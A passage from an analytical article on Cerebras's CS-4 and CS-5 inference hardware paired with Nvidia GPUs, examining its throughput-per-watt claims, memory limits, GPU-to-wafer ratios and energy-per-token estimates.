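The Nvidia version uses GB300 racks to read prompts, CS-3s to write answers and Dynamo, Nvidia's open-source software, to coordinate them. Dynamo can send a request to a GPU that already holds part of the conversation's cache, so the system doesn't have to read the same text again. When Nvidia announced the partnership on December 1, it expected the system to reach Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year. The companies also plan to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks with CS-4s and CS-5s in 2027.

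Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that neither company named a customer or gave a speed or power figure. The companies promise greater throughput per megawatt, but the size of the gain depends on how many GPUs each wafer needs. One GB300 rack draws about as much power as six CS-3s, so a few extra racks would cancel the gain.

### Is the CS-4 ten times as efficient as the CS-3?

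Cerebras claims a gain of up to tenfold in throughput per watt, while Xie and colleagues estimate a slight gain at best. The two figures are probably based on different comparisons.

In its launch announcement, Cerebras attributed the tenfold gain to "the CS-4 solution" but the doubling in speed to the CS-4 itself. The "solution" could include GPUs that process the prompts. A chart of the gain in Cerebras's launch article omits the model, the speed per user and the number of GPUs. Cerebras repeated the claim on a product page in November without adding any conditions.

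The hardware alone can't supply a tenfold gain. According to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a three-wafer rack has six times the computing power and bandwidth of a CS-3 by most measures. It also draws about 5.7 times as much electricity, so performance per watt improves by 6%.

If the factor of ten includes the fivefold gain from GPUs, the CS-4 has to supply only the remaining factor of two. It could do so in a comparison at equal speed, as the imaginary machine from the first section illustrates. That machine takes 10 milliseconds to read the weights and a quarter of a millisecond for each user. A faster version takes half as long for both. It draws 1.9 times the power, as a CS-4 wafer does compared with a CS-3.

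| Machine | Users at once | Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Throughput (tokens per second) | Throughput per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 | 62.5 | 1,500 | 1 |
| Twice as fast, same users | 24 | 125 | 3,000 | 1.06 |
| Twice as fast, same speed for each user | 88 | 62.5 | 5,500 | 1.9 |

Xie and colleagues' conclusion matches the second row, and Cerebras's claim could come from the third. In this example, the original machine is close to its top speed, so it can serve few users. The faster machine has time left over, which it can use to serve more users.

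Memory may prevent Cerebras from doing this, because the CS-4's wafers have no more room for KV caches than the CS-3's. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses the example of Kimi K3, a model with 3 trillion weights that needs 59 wafers. A layer takes up about 16 of a wafer's 44 gigabytes, so a wafer holding one layer that needs a KV cache has about 28 gigabytes left for all users' caches. Once that space is full, raising the clock speed doesn't make room for more users.

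Both figures can therefore be right. For short conversations, a tenfold gain is plausible when a system with GPUs is compared with a CS-3 without them. For long conversations, Xie and colleagues' estimate better reflects the gain from the CS-4 itself. CS-3s can also use GPUs, as they did in November, so a customer choosing between the two generations can expect at most about a twofold gain, even by Cerebras's figures.

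Cerebras could avoid the memory limit by leaving the KV caches on the GPUs. The GPUs would handle attention, the part of each layer that uses the cache, and the wafers would do the rest. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras claims to support this arrangement. However, data would have to cross the network at every layer for every token, so customers would lose much of the speed they are paying for.

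The Next Web considers the tenfold claim plausible partly because a CS-4 rack draws about half as much power as comparable AMD and Nvidia racks. But Cerebras compares the CS-4 with the CS-3, which draws even less power.

### A third of a joule per token

For the largest models, Cerebras aims to produce 3 million tokens per second per megawatt with the CS-5. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so each token would use about 0.33 joules. A 400-token answer would use about 133 joules, as much as a 10-watt LED bulb uses in 13 seconds. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens would cost about half a cent.

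By twenty times the throughput, Cerebras probably means a twentyfold gain per megawatt. A twentieth of the 3 million target is 150,000 tokens per second per megawatt, close to the 192,000 estimated above for CS-3s working alone. The large improvement would then come from the CS-5, not the CS-4.

The real energy use could be higher than 0.33 joules per token. Cerebras didn't specify whether the megawatt includes GPUs. If it doesn't, and GPUs use a third of a site's computing power, the figure rises to 0.5 joules. Cooling at a PUE of 1.25 would raise it to about 0.6. Cerebras also specified "output tokens" for the speed target but only "tokens" for throughput. If the 3 million included prompt tokens, the target would be much easier to meet, because prompts are often many times longer than answers.

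The CS-5 may not reach its speed and throughput targets at the same time either. Speed and throughput trade off, so Cerebras may have taken the two figures from different settings. To meet both targets at once, the CS-5 would have to serve 600 users per megawatt at 5,000 tokens per second each, for a total of 3 million tokens per second per megawatt.

Nvidia usually publishes efficiency gains as ratios between its own systems. For example, it cites an analysis by the research firm Signal65 in which GB200 racks produced more than ten times as many tokens per watt as the previous generation, Hopper. Converting that ratio into joules per token requires knowing how much energy Hopper used per token. Combining measured speeds with rated power gives a rough comparison.

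| System | Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Joules per token | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight B200 GPUs with TileRT, GLM-5 | 340 | 42 | Measured speed, rated power |
| Eight B200 GPUs with TileRT, GLM-5, short prompts | 494 | 29 | Measured speed, rated power |
| 40 CS-3s, large model | 750 | 5.2 | Estimate from Xie and colleagues' sizing |
| CS-3s with GPUs for prompts, large model | 750 | About 1 | Same estimate with the fivefold gain |
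| CS-5, largest models | Up to 5,000 | 0.33 | Cerebras's target |

The first two rows use the TileRT speeds that Shan and colleagues measured and assume that a server with eight B200s draws its full rated power of about 14.3 kilowatts. They probably overstate the GPUs' energy use, because a server rarely draws that much for one user. Even at half that power, the GPUs would use about three times as much energy per token as the estimate for CS-3s without GPUs, and they would be slower. GLM-5 is also smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which favors the GPUs in this comparison.

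GPUs use far less energy per token when speed matters less. GLM-5 uses about 42 billion weights for each token, which requires about 84 billion operations. A GB300 rack making full use of its 8-bit arithmetic would need only 0.03 joules per token. Generating answers never keeps the arithmetic units fully busy, but at a tenth of the maximum the rack would use 0.3 joules, about the same as the CS-5's target. GPUs serving many users at low speed may therefore already be as efficient as Cerebras hopes to be in 2027. The CS-5 would be unusual in combining that efficiency with very high speed.

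The whole fleet won't reach the CS-5's efficiency by the end of 2027. If CS-5s use a tenth of the 600 megawatts, as estimated in the last section, CS-3s use 75 megawatts, and CS-4s use the rest, average throughput per megawatt would be about seven times that of CS-3s working alone. With Cerebras's tenfold figure for the CS-4, the average would be about ten times. Both averages assume that every site has GPUs to process prompts and gets the full fivefold gain.

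### A fixed mix of machines

Xie and colleagues object to combined systems mainly because they fix the ratio of GPUs to wafers, while the best ratio keeps changing. Reasoning models increased the work of writing because they produce long chains of thought before answering. Agents then reduced the work of reading because they call a model repeatedly with mostly the same text, so the operator can reuse the stored cache. A machine may stay in service for five years or more, and one ratio is unlikely to suit it for that long.

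Cerebras partly agrees. Feldman told analysts that the approach suits "known traffic patterns." SiliconANGLE reported in March that James Wang, the company's director of product marketing, called it ideal for "large, stable workloads" and added that most customers have a mix. OpenAI probably comes closest to that ideal because it sends so many requests, though its traffic could change quickly when it releases a new model.

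However, only part of the mix is fixed. NVIDIA's design with Cerebras lets an operator move GPUs to other work when there are fewer prompts to read. If there are too many prompts, the wafers can read some of them, as they did before November, though less efficiently. A large cloud provider can also combine customers with different needs, so that one company's long prompts balance another's long answers.

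This helps more with idle GPUs than with a shortage of wafers. Both changes that Xie and colleagues describe shifted work from reading to writing. If that continues, an operator can find other jobs for its GPUs, but they will still take up power that could have run more wafers. The site would stay busy but produce fewer fast tokens per megawatt than Cerebras had planned.

### More tokens from the same electricity

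A site that is already running at its power limit and turning customers away can use a reduction in energy per token to serve more customers rather than to cut its electricity use. At full load, 600 megawatts of computers use 600 megawatt-hours every hour, whether each token takes 5 joules or a third of a joule. Feldman said in August that getting more tokens from a given amount of power means more revenue.

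Demand may grow quickly enough to absorb the gain. Talpade cites Goldman Sachs estimates that demand for AI inference will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, while data center capacity will grow only 2.2-fold. Meeting that demand would require about 11 times as many tokens per megawatt, even if all the new capacity were in use.

Faster systems also encourage customers to use more tokens per task. Sean Lie, Cerebras's chief technology officer, argues that a system 30 times as fast lets an agent do more than ten times as much reasoning or checking in the same time. If energy per token fell to a twentieth but an agent wrote 30 times as many tokens, each task would use 50% more electricity than before.

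Total energy use could still fall if demand grew more slowly than efficiency. If throughput per megawatt rose twentyfold and demand only fivefold, Cerebras would need a quarter as much power. It could then leave machines idle or open fewer new sites. But OpenAI's existing order would not shrink, because OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts rather than a number of tokens.
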